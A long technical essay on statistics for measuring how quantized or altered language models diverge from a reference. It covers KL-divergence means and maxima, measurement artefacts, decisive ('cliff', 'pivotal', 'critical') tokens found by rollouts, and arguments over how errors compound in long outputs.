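Before the update, Q5_K_XL had half the mean divergence of Q4_K_XL, but its maximum was only 6 percent lower. The coarser Q3_K_XL had a lower maximum than either, despite a mean more than four times that of Q5_K_XL. The maximum for Q5_K_XL was 5.54 nats. If the original model gave one token a probability of 100 percent at that position, Q5_K_XL gave the same token 0.4 percent.

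The 99.9th percentile adds little information beyond the mean. It is about 30 times the mean for three of the four copies and 34 times for the fourth. In the full table, which includes copies from other publishers, the ratio is between 28 and 36 for 22 of the 29 copies. A reader could therefore predict most of the percentiles from the means alone, but not the maxima.

If both tables come from the same test text, the average of Q4_K_XL's worst 0.1 percent of tokens lies between the 99.9th percentile, 0.41 nats, and the maximum, 5.89 nats. Reporting that tail average would show whether the worst token is an isolated case (an average near 0.41) or one of many nearly as bad (an average near 5.89).

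For the March update, Unsloth changed its method to lower the maximum directly, because it considers the maximum useful for "massive outliers". The maximum fell by 51 percent for Q4_K_XL and 42 percent for Q5_K_XL. Both files also grew, by 7.8 and 6 percent, so some of the reduction may come from the extra bits. The two coarser files shrank, and their maxima fell only slightly. The update table lists only sizes and maxima, so it doesn't show whether the second-worst token also improved. If Unsloth used the same text to guide the changes and to measure the new maxima, the update may not have fixed the worst tokens in other texts.

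The maximum is even less consistent in a forum post, *Comparing sub 50GB Llama 4 Scout quants (KLD/Top P)*, which covers 11 heavily quantized copies of Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The copy with the lowest mean, 0.164 nats, has the highest maximum, 28.2. The copy with the lowest maximum, 17.6, has twice that mean and the highest 99.9th percentile, 12.8. The same copy is closer to the original by both mean and maximum in only 26 of the 55 possible pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

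The author finds the maximum of 28.2 "not super concerning" because the same copy's 99.9th percentile is a reasonable 4.2. That percentile shows that such tokens are rare, but it is no evidence that they are harmless, because it would be the same whatever happened at the worst token.

### Extreme values that come from the measurement

A record maximum can also depend on how the tester did the calculation. Nikolić and colleagues put the size of a complete next-token distribution at about 485 kilobytes per position for a model with 248,320 possible tokens, which would come to some 120 gigabytes for a 250,000-token test. They therefore keep only the most probable tokens, up to 60 per position. If a token on the original's list is missing from the copy's list, its stored probability is zero and the divergence is infinite, so the tester has to substitute a small number.

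The log-probability assigned to a missing token limits the maximum divergence a test can record. localbench keeps 40 tokens and gives a missing one a log-probability 2 below the lowest on the list. Suppose the original is certain of a token and the copy's 40th token has a log-probability of −9. If the copy's list omits the original's token, the test records a divergence of 11 nats, even if the true value is 20. The assigned value hardly affects the mean of a good copy, but it can completely determine the maximum.

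Sampling filters cause the same problem. Athmaram and colleagues compare the distributions after removing the least probable tokens. If the filter removes a token from the copy's distribution but not from the original's, the divergence is again infinite, so they mix a small uniform probability into both distributions. For a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B, the mean divergence was 0.237 nats with the filter on the copy and 0.063 without it, although the copy's weights were the same.

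Rounding matters most for the best copies. KL divergence can't be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, produced negative values at 30 percent of tokens for one 8-bit copy and 12 percent for another. The function understated the first copy's mean by 19 percent. Other common ways of computing the divergence produced infinite values. A single infinite value makes the mean and the maximum infinite, but the median and most percentiles remain usable.

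The llama.cpp documentation includes a baseline comparison of two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 8B that differ only in number format. The mean divergence is 0.000025 nats and the maximum is 0.012, nearly 500 times larger. A large ratio of maximum to mean therefore does not by itself indicate damage.

### When large losses do little harm

*When Mean CE Fails* (Guo, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite problem, in which a few large losses raise the mean cross-entropy (CE) although the model works about as well as before. Veličković and colleagues also described this problem.

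One experiment used 120 invented facts about fictional places and people, with 30 differently worded questions about each. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 20 of the questions about each fact, passing through the training set 12 times, and tested on the other ten, 1,200 questions in all. After each pass, the experiment measured the loss on the correct answers and the share of questions the model answered correctly.

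Mean loss was lowest after the fourth pass, at 0.216 nats, and had risen by 60 percent to 0.346 by the twelfth. Accuracy fell only from 87.7 to 84.8 percent. The median loss kept falling, from 0.0009 to 0.0001, while the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49. The model was becoming more certain of most answers and more badly wrong about a few. Over the 12 passes, these statistics had the following correlations with the share of wrong answers:

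| Statistic of the loss | Greedy choice | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 95th percentile | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 99th percentile | −0.09 | −0.25 |

The mean tracks accuracy poorly because it was about 0.34 after both the first and last passes, even though the model's accuracy on the questions rose from 73 to 85 percent. The median tracks accuracy well largely because it fell during the first few passes, when accuracy was rising quickly.

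The median is a worse guide to when training should stop. It was lowest after the twelfth pass, whereas the mean and the 95th percentile were both lowest after the fourth, when accuracy was highest. The three-point fall in accuracy is significant if failures are the concern, because the number of wrong answers rose by nearly a quarter, from about 148 to 182.

Guo and colleagues also found that most of the questions with the highest losses were fill-in-the-blank items such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats", where the model wrote a question mark instead of the name "Skyhold". The model answered correctly when the question was worded differently, so they attribute the losses to the format rather than to lost knowledge. A user who typed the fill-in version would still get a question mark. Mean loss also rose from 0.20 to 0.32 on the questions that the model answered correctly, so some of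 the increase was harmless.

Their other experiment used distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's next-token distributions. The teacher and students were tiny language models of the same size that wrote children's stories. One student learned from the teacher's full distribution, and the others learned only from its 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens at each position. Claude Sonnet 4 then rated 200 story continuations by each model from 1 to 5.

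| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, full distribution | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the worst mean loss and the best rating. It never learned what probability to give unusual words, so it has a very large loss whenever a real story contains one. Its loss exceeds 10 nats on 2.9 percent of tokens, compared with 0.4 percent for the teacher. When the student writes its own story, it can leave those words out, and the story still reads well. Its rating was significantly better than the full-distribution student's, but not significantly better than the teacher's.

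Across 15 saved versions of these models, the rating correlated at −0.94 with median loss but only −0.22 with mean loss. Across 18 versions of ordinary models of different sizes and training settings, both correlations were −0.98. The mean therefore tracks the rating well when training improves all tokens together, but not when training makes common tokens better and rare ones worse. Guo and colleagues suggest reporting the mean, median and 95th percentile together, and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

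These results don't show that the median is a safe choice for long outputs. The short stories were judged by their average rating, which can also hide rare failures, and one odd word in a story of about 100 words rarely ruins it. If the task had been to copy account numbers, the extra losses above 10 nats could have mattered most. The experiments also used small models and measured loss against existing text rather than divergence from a reference model.

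The right statistic depends on the question. The median describes a typical token and suits tasks that tolerate occasional oddities. The mean puts an upper limit on how common large divergences can be and is the basis for guarantees about whole outputs. A high percentile shows where the worst tokens begin, and a tail average measures how bad they are as a group. The maximum is most useful for finding a position that someone should read. None of these statistics measures how many outputs a user would find spoiled.

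### Counting outputs instead of tokens

Suppose a tester scores two copies on 250 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and each copy has 250 tokens with a divergence of 5 nats and almost none elsewhere. The first copy has one such token in every answer, while the second has all 250 in a single answer. The mean, median, percentiles, tail average and maximum are the same for both, because they pool all the tokens and ignore which answer each came from. Yet the first copy may have spoiled every answer, and the second only one. If the bad tokens fell at random, 63 percent of the answers would contain at least one.

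The remedy is to take the largest divergence within each output and report the share of outputs in which it exceeds a threshold. That share is 100 percent for the first copy and 0.4 percent for the second. Li and colleagues' rule for discarding training answers works this way. The share's margin of error is also more reliable, because separate outputs are closer to independent than neighbouring tokens are. If 10 percent of 250 outputs exceed the threshold, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points.

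The threshold is hard to choose. Helcig and colleagues' 5.7-bit copy of Qwen3-8B rarely changed the top choice, but it did so in all 15 answers, from once in a cookie recipe to 20 times in an explanation of mRNA vaccines. If any such change counts as a failure, the copy fails on every answer, even if all the differences are stylistic. A threshold on divergence can be stricter, but nobody has established a value at which harm begins, so reporting the share at several values makes sense.

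Unsloth (2026) now publishes a test of freely generated outputs. The original and the copy each continue 300 prompts for 32 tokens using greedy decoding, and the score appears to be the share of prompts on which all 32 tokens match. One very coarse copy has the same top choice as the original at about 77 percent of tokens but scores only about 8 percent on this test. Unsloth advises against using copies this coarse for tool-calling tasks.

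The two figures also show why the share of affected outputs has to be measured directly. If each token matched independently with a probability of 0.77, all 32 would match on about one prompt in 4,300. The actual rate is hundreds of times higher, presumably because some continuations are easy throughout and the mismatches are concentrated in the others. The test has the same weakness as counting every change of top choice, since it would count "New York City" in place of "Queens, New York" as a failure. It also misses anything that goes wrong after the first 32 tokens.

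The share of outputs with a bad token also depends on output length, so the length should be reported with it. With one bad token per 10,000 on average, about 10 percent of 1,000-token outputs contain at least one, compared with 63 percent of 10,000-token outputs. The largest divergence per output doesn't distinguish between one bad token and 20, so the number of tokens over the threshold is also worth reporting.

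A tester can exclude many harmless cases by counting only positions where the original gave one token a probability of, say, 99 percent or more. Copy D's digit would still count, but the rule would miss harmful changes at positions where no token reached that threshold. It also relies on the original being right.

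## Tokens that decide how an output ends

Suppose the reference model is factorising 1,092 and must write either 3 or 7 next. In this invented example, it reaches the right answer 95 percent of the time after writing 3 and 5 percent of the time after writing 7. The reference gives the two digits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a copy gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence at this token is only 0.12 nats, but if the copy picks the token and the reference writes the rest, the chance of a right answer drops from 86 to 68 percent. A much larger divergence in how likely the two models are to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City" would do no harm, because both are correct.

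In general, if V(x) is the success probability after token x, letting the copy pick a single token changes the success probability by

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] V(x)

This change is at most the total variation times the difference between the highest and lowest V(x). How much a shift in probability matters depends on V. Comparing next-token distributions can't determine V, because V comes from the task and the text that would follow.

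When a model is confident about a token, a low divergence means that greedy decoding still picks the same token. *ProvenAI* (2026), which compares a model's predictions with and without part of its context, gives a bound for positions where one distribution assigns its top token a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the other distribution has a different top token, the KL divergence is at least 2(½ − ε)², or 0.48 nats when the top token has a probability of 0.99. A high divergence doesn't prove that the token changes, let alone the final answer. Copy B, for example, kept the reference's top choice.

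How often large divergences matter seems to depend on which models are being compared. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used KL divergence to find where two models disagreed most, then sampled short continuations from both. Most of the differences were superficial, such as the dollar sign that opens a formula or the marks that begin a heading. *LightReasoner* (2025) compared a strong model with a weak one on mathematics and found that the divergence spiked at arithmetic and logical steps. The divergence averaged 1.99 nats where the models had different top choices and 0.17 where they agreed.

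*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The two versions had almost identical next-token distributions at more than 83 or more than 98 percent of positions, depending on the training method. When the original wrote the solutions but took a small fraction of its tokens from the trained version, its accuracy gradually rose to the trained version's level. The opposite swap lowered the trained version's accuracy to the original's level. One plausible reading is that large divergences matter most when one model is much better at the task, while models of similar ability may differ mainly in habits such as formatting.

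A token's identity is a poor predictor of whether it affects how an output ends. In the same experiment, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at positions with high divergence, yet most occurrences of "the" had low divergence. Uncertainty is not a reliable predictor either. Some researchers use "fork token" for any token at which the model's distribution has high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over several options. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10 percent of these tokens helped to plan the solution, and many just varied the phrasing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting its probability between "company" and "company's", and recommends generating continuations from both options to see whether the choice has any effect.

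The final answer often stays the same even when the text changes. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) suppressed one word in each of a set of grade-school mathematics questions and compared Qwen-3.5-4B's answers before and after. The final answer changed in 23 percent of cases. More answers went from wrong to right (13.5 percent) than from right to wrong (4.6 percent).

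### Measuring success probability with rollouts

Researchers estimate the probability of success from rollouts, as in the factorisation of 1,092. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability the potential and usually estimates it from 128 rollouts. The method needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests.

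The estimates are noisy. With 64 rollouts and a true success probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.06. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.09, so the estimate can easily fall by 0.1 from one token to the next even when the true probability hasn't changed. Using four times as many rollouts would halve these standard errors.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tracked how the mix of final answers changed as two 8-billion-parameter models worked through multiple-choice questions. The measured mix fluctuated constantly with 20 rollouts per position, but with 1,000 it was smooth almost everywhere, apart from a few abrupt changes. They conclude that most of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens came from sampling noise. The continuations were short, at most 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other.

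One identity helps to separate real changes from noise. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after each possible next token, weighted by how often the model picks it:

V(before) = Σ p(x) V(x)

A token can therefore lower the success probability only if some alternative would have been better, and only to the extent that the model might have picked that alternative. If the model picks a token with probability π, the alternatives have a combined probability of 1 − π, so writing the token can lower the success probability by at most 1 − π, even if every alternative would have led to a correct answer. This limit is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.99.

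### Forking, pivotal and critical tokens

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) define a forking token by its effect on the outcome, regardless of whether the outcome is right or wrong. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each question with greedy decoding. At every position, they then tried each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, generated 30 continuations from each, and recorded the final answers. They used a statistical test to look for points where the mix of answers changed suddenly.

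One question involved an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, the correct answer. Then the model wrote "Mia" as the start of the name Mia Sara, an actress born on the same day in 1967, and almost all continuations ended with Mia Sara. Other deciding tokens were less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

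The test found at least one fork in 63 percent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 percent of answers to general-knowledge questions, 27 percent of answers to grade-school mathematics problems and 7 percent of short stories. It found none in the answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips. Each task had only about 30 examples, because analysing a single answer took around a million tokens.

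The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a small Microsoft model, uses success probability instead. A pivotal token raises or lowers that probability by more than a fixed amount. The report's example is a GPT-4o solution, with the probability estimated from 529 rollouts per position and a threshold of 0.2. The solution had a 31 percent chance of success at the start. The token "negative" raised the chance sharply, and a later "(a" lowered it again. Both were less likely than the model's top choice, but some tokens far less likely than "negative" were not pivotal.

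To save rollouts, the Phi-4 team compared the success probability at the two ends of a passage and split the passage in half only if the two differed enough. This can miss a token that lowers the success probability if a later token in the same passage raises it again. The team used the tokens it found to train Phi-4 to prefer the better alternative.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, define a critical token as the first token in a wrong solution after which none of 64 rollouts succeeds and the success rate stays below 5 percent for the rest of the solution. They found one in all 100 wrong solutions from the MATH benchmark and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. These high rates are not very surprising, because a wrong solution's probability of success must fall to zero by the time the model has written its answer.

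In one example from Lin and colleagues, the word "owed" led to a wrong answer every time, while "paid" made a correct one much more likely. When they banned the critical token and made the model choose another, about 30 percent of first attempts succeeded, and more than 90 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. Restarting a wrong solution anywhere gives the model another chance, so this result needs a comparison with other tokens. *Finding the Cracks* (2026), which identified critical tokens differently, by rewording the problem, found that replacing them improved accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens.

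A decisive token often differs from the mistake that a reader would mark. In 65 percent of the GSM8K solutions and 87 percent of the MATH solutions, the critical token was different from the error that human annotators had marked. On GSM8K it came before the error about as often as after it, while on MATH it usually came before. The Phi-4 report describes a solution in which the model could either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to make a mistake with one of them.

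### How the cliff-token method works

Ko and colleagues define a cliff token as one at which the success probability falls by more than noise can easily explain. The probability doesn't have to reach zero, as it does for a critical token, and the size of the required drop isn't fixed, as it is for a pivotal token.

| Term | What has to change | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Forking token | The mix of final answers, right or wrong | A statistical test for a sudden change |
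| Pivotal token | Success probability, up or down | Fixed, such as 0.2 |
| Critical token | Success probability, down | Must reach zero and then stay below 5% |
| Cliff token | Success probability, down | A drop of about 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the noise |

The method starts with one complete solution to a problem, which the researchers keep whether or not it is correct. At every token, 64 rollouts give an estimate p̂ of the success probability. To save computing time, the rollouts stop once the estimate has been zero for 20 tokens in a row. A token at position t is a cliff token if

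p̂ₜ₋₁ − p̂ₜ > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE

SE = √( [p̂ₜ₋₁(1 − p̂ₜ₋₁) + p̂ₜ(1 − p̂ₜ)] / 64 )

The 0.1 excludes drops too small to matter. Ko and colleagues took it from Bachmann and colleagues, who still count a solution as steadily improving if its drops are no larger than 0.1. SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and 1.645 is the usual multiplier for a one-sided test at the 95 percent level. In one solution by Qwen3-4B, the estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. The standard error was 0.083, which put the threshold at 0.24. The drop of 0.35 exceeded it, so the token counted as a cliff token. A drop from 0.6 to 0.4 would have been below that threshold.

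Ko and colleagues applied the method to seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 problems from GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems similar to GSM8K, 100 from the harder MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. The resulting 1,610 solutions contained 709 cliff tokens. The work took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, because the computation grows with the square of a solution's length. A 1,000-token solution requires 64 rollouts from each of 1,000 positions, averaging about 500 tokens each, for a total of 32 million tokens.

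To test whether cliff tokens matter, the researchers generated new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff token in each solution. Rollouts from before the token were free to produce it again. For the 21 wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K that contained a cliff token, the success rate was 0.60 from before the token and 0.23 from after it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is 0.23 to 0.50. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved all 21 problems at least once from before the token, but only 86 percent from after it.

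Restarting before the first cliff token also worked better than restarting before the critical token in 18 of 19 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the average success rate over all wrong solutions was 0.43 when restarting before the first cliff token and 0.12 when restarting before the critical token, counting solutions without a cliff token as zero. This makes sense because most of the drop in success probability often happens before the token at which it reaches zero.

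New rollouts matter because the rollouts that identified the cliff tokens exaggerate the drops. A token is more likely to pass the threshold if chance made the estimate before it too high or the estimate after it too low. If the true success probability stays at 0.5, noise alone produces a large enough drop at about one token in 300, so a solution of several hundred tokens could easily contain a false alarm. Raising the 0.1 in the formula to 0.2 makes false alarms much rarer but also cuts the number of cliff tokens from 709 to 202. Ko and colleagues rejected the higher value because it missed many tokens that clearly triggered failures.

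They also tried comparing estimates only every few tokens to reduce computation. With a gap of four tokens, the flagged passages contained only 41 percent of the original cliff tokens. They attribute the missing tokens to real recoveries within a passage, but false alarms would disappear in the same way.

### Cliffs where the model was almost certain

Ko and colleagues divide cliff tokens into three types. A deterministic cliff token is the model's top choice and has a probability above about 0.99. An uncertain cliff token is also the top choice, but other tokens have a meaningful share of the probability. A sampled-off cliff token is one that random sampling picked instead of the model's top choice.

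| Model and tokens | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, cliff tokens | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 69.1% | 27.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cliff tokens | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all tokens | 66.8% | 28.3% | 4.8% |

Sampled-off tokens are much more common among cliff tokens than in ordinary text. Replacing each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliff tokens with the model's top choice raised the success probability in 15 cases.

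Of Qwen3-8B's 96 cliff tokens, 46 are deterministic cliffs, which Ko and colleagues see as systematic failures that models in the same family share. Given the same preceding text, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had the same top choice as Qwen3-8B at 44 of those 46 positions.

But the identity for success probability rules out this interpretation. A token with a probability above 0.99 can lower the success probability by at most 0.01, because nearly all the rollouts that start before the token will also contain it. A cliff requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18, so the deterministic cliffs must be almost entirely noise, unless the rollouts differed in some way from the model's normal sampling. The small model's agreement isn't evidence of a shared failure either, because most near-certain tokens are easy to predict.

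The new rollouts support the same conclusion. Across all solutions with a cliff token, right or wrong, the average success rate fell by 0.26 at the first cliff token for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. If false alarms are equally likely at any type of token, about 69 percent of Qwen3-8B's false alarms should be at near-certain tokens. Its 46 deterministic cliffs would then give a rough estimate of 67 false alarms among its 96 cliff tokens. The same calculation gives about 42 of 127 for Llama-3.1-8B, so most of that model's cliff tokens are probably real.

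A model can be almost certain of a wrong token, but its success probability will already be low before it writes the token, so there is no cliff at the mistake. Either the probability fell earlier, or the model never had much chance of solving the problem. For example, Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 wrong AIME solutions by Llama-3.2-1B, where the success probability never reached 0.05.

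Divergence cannot reveal such a mistake either. A perfect copy of the model repeats the mistake with a divergence of zero, so the mean, percentiles, tail average and maximum all miss it, as they would miss any decisive token that the two models share. Only checking the answers would reveal it.

Conversely, copy D's bad digit has a large divergence but would never appear as a cliff token in the reference's solutions, because the reference always writes the correct digit. Measuring how much harm the bad digit does requires inserting it into the text and seeing what follows.

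### Neutral and divergent differences

Fu, Ge and colleagues (*R2R*, 2025) ran a test of this kind on two reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted to generate most of each answer with the small model and use the large one only where necessary. The large model first answered 2,094 questions on mathematics, coding and other subjects, generating 7.6 million tokens. The researchers then ran the small model on this fixed text and recorded every position where its top choice differed from the large model's.

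At each of these positions, the researchers inserted the small model's token and had the large model continue to the end of the sentence. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the result with the original sentence. It labelled the difference neutral if the meaning, reasoning and conclusion were the same, as when "let us" replaces "let's", and divergent otherwise. "Divergent" here refers to a difference in what the sentences mean, unlike "KL divergence", which measures how far apart two distributions are.

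| Subject | Tokens that differ | Tokens labelled divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half of the differences were therefore neutral. The others still number about 178 per answer, so changing the meaning of a sentence is a much weaker criterion than changing the final result. Ko and colleagues found fewer than one cliff token per solution, though their models and tasks were different and their solutions were mostly shorter.

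Fu and colleagues used the labels to train a small network that predicts divergent tokens as the small model writes and hands those tokens to the large model. The combination solved 55 percent of AIME problems, compared with 12 percent for the small model alone and 57 percent for the large one. The large model wrote only about 12 percent of the tokens. When the network was trained to predict all differences instead, the combination solved 40 percent, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the tokens. Presumably, many of those tokens only replaced harmless wording.

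A label based on one sentence can be wrong about the final answer, because a divergent token may begin a different but equally good solution and a neutral one may lead to trouble several sentences later. Fu and colleagues could have continued every answer to its end and checked it, but this would have taken too much computation for so many tokens. They also used only greedy decoding, so if the two models were nearly tied between the same two words and picked different ones, the position counts as a difference, even though both models would write each word about half the time when sampling.

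R2R covers code and general questions as well as mathematics, but most of the evidence linking single tokens to final results comes from mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. The models tested are also small by current standards, and most of the solutions are no longer than a few thousand tokens. A long program gives a model more places to fail, but it may also give it more chances to detect an error by running the code. None of these experiments measured the net effect.

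## How one wrong token affects the rest of the output

The best-known argument that long outputs are bound to fail comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

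LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and can't be fixed without a major redesign. If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of making the whole answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. For half of all 10,000-token outputs to be correct, that chance would have to be about 0.007 percent, or one token in 14,400.

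### What the argument assumes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and lists three premises behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. LeCun has acknowledged that the argument assumes independence. A version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called this a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself.

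Independence matters less than it seems to. Call a token fatal if the output cannot end correctly after it, and let eₜ be the probability that token t is fatal when no earlier token was. Then

P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

as long as the model completes the answer correctly whenever it avoids fatal tokens. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, whether or not errors are independent. The decay is exponential if eₜ stays above some fixed value, and it can be much slower if eₜ falls as the text grows.

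Under this definition, a token that the model later corrects is also not fatal. Qwen3-4B, for example, miscalculated a value as 443 and then fixed it, so a correct answer was still possible after the error. Anyone who uses the rate of ordinary mistakes in LeCun's formula will therefore overestimate how often long outputs fail.

Whether errors are independent matters when the error rate e is an average over many outputs. Suppose one token in 10,000 is wrong on average and each output has 10,000 tokens. If the errors are independent, 37 percent of outputs contain none, but if they all fall in one tenth of the outputs, at least 90 percent contain none. Errors clustered in this way in Unsloth's coarsest copies, which matched the original for 32 tokens far more often than they would have if mismatches were independent.

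A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a text can become statistically unlike the training data as it gets longer without becoming incoherent or false.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* formalizes LeCun's argument. If, as long as the text is still acceptable, each new token has a probability of at least ε of being an error too large for the task to tolerate, then an output of L tokens is acceptable with probability at most exp(−εL). But the proof assumes that adding text never brings an output closer to the correct one, which rules out later tokens repairing an error.

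### Unequal error rates and key tokens

A constant error rate is unrealistic, since a model is more likely to go wrong in a calculation than in the middle of a common phrase. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, base their reply to LeCun on this. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, which depend on distant text or general knowledge, and the remaining tokens, which mostly follow from grammar and nearby text. Each group has its own error rate:

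P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Unequal rates alone do not make long outputs safer. When error rates are small, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, so the product of all the survival probabilities is

P(correct) ≈ exp(−Σ eᵢ)

The share of outputs that survive depends almost entirely on the sum of the tokens' error rates. If 10,000 tokens each have an error rate of 0.01 percent, the sum is 1 and 36.8 percent of outputs survive. The same share survives if 900 key tokens have an error rate of 0.1 percent each and the other 9,100 tokens add 0.1 between them, because the sum is still 1. Doubling the length of the output with the same mix of tokens raises the sum to 2, and survival falls to 13.5 percent in both cases.

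Arbuzov and colleagues get a slower decay by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The table shows how much the decay depends on this assumption, using invented values: 90 key tokens in a 1,000-token output, a 1 percent error rate for key tokens and no errors elsewhere.

| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
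| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Not at all | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The evidence they cite does not show which row is right. They cite Fang and colleagues' finding that fewer than a tenth of tokens depend strongly on distant text, but if that share stays the same, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. They also cite a system that compressed its context by 99 percent with less than 1.5 percent loss of accuracy, and take this to mean that the number of key tokens has a ceiling. That result shows how little of the earlier text a model needs to read, but not how many of the tokens it writes have to be right. The 7 in the factorisation of 1,092 would probably not count as a key token by Fang and colleagues' measure, because everything the model needed was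 close by.

They also cite majority voting, which samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common answer. It raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 percentage points. Contrary to their argument, such a gain could occur even if every token had the same error rate, because wrong solutions would tend to end in different answers, while correct ones would agree.

Even with an error rate of one in 100,000 per token, errors in the other tokens alone would spoil 63 percent of 100,000-token outputs. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that this rate approaches zero as the model has more text to go on, but it would have to fall quickly to keep the expected number of errors bounded. If the rate at position t fell in proportion to 1/t, the expected number of errors would still grow without limit, although slowly.

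Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis, not a derivation. They have not measured k and the two error rates together on any benchmark or fitted the predicted curves to data. Their formula shows what would have to be true for very long outputs to be reliable without repair.

### Why the number of errors can grow with the square of length

LeCun's formula treats an output as unrecoverable after its first error. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, have studied what happens after that error. Recordings of a careful driver mostly show the middle of the lane. If a program trained on them drifts towards the edge of the road, the recordings barely cover its situation, so it is likely to make another mistake.

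Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that when a program learns to imitate an expert, its expected number of wrong steps can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the program errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert would reach. Over T steps, the probability that it errs at all is at most Tε. The first error may lead to up to T wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps can be as high as about T²ε.

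Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the errors really do grow this way. A model predicts a sequence, and the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

The same formula describes a model that computes each bit of a string from the previous one. One error makes every later bit wrong until a second error flips the bits back. With an error rate of 0.0001 and a string of 1,000 bits, the model gets 0.1 bits wrong on average when it is scored on fixed text, where the tester supplies the correct previous bit each time. It gets 47 wrong on average when it continues from its own output, so scoring on fixed text would miss almost all of these errors.

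The square applies to the number of wrong steps. If the whole output is judged only as right or wrong, further errors cannot make it worse, and the probability of failure is at most Tε.

Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the number of errors grows only in proportion to the length T. Suppose the expert could take over after any single mistake and finish with an extra loss of at most u. If the program has an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its total extra loss is at most uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and does not depend on T.

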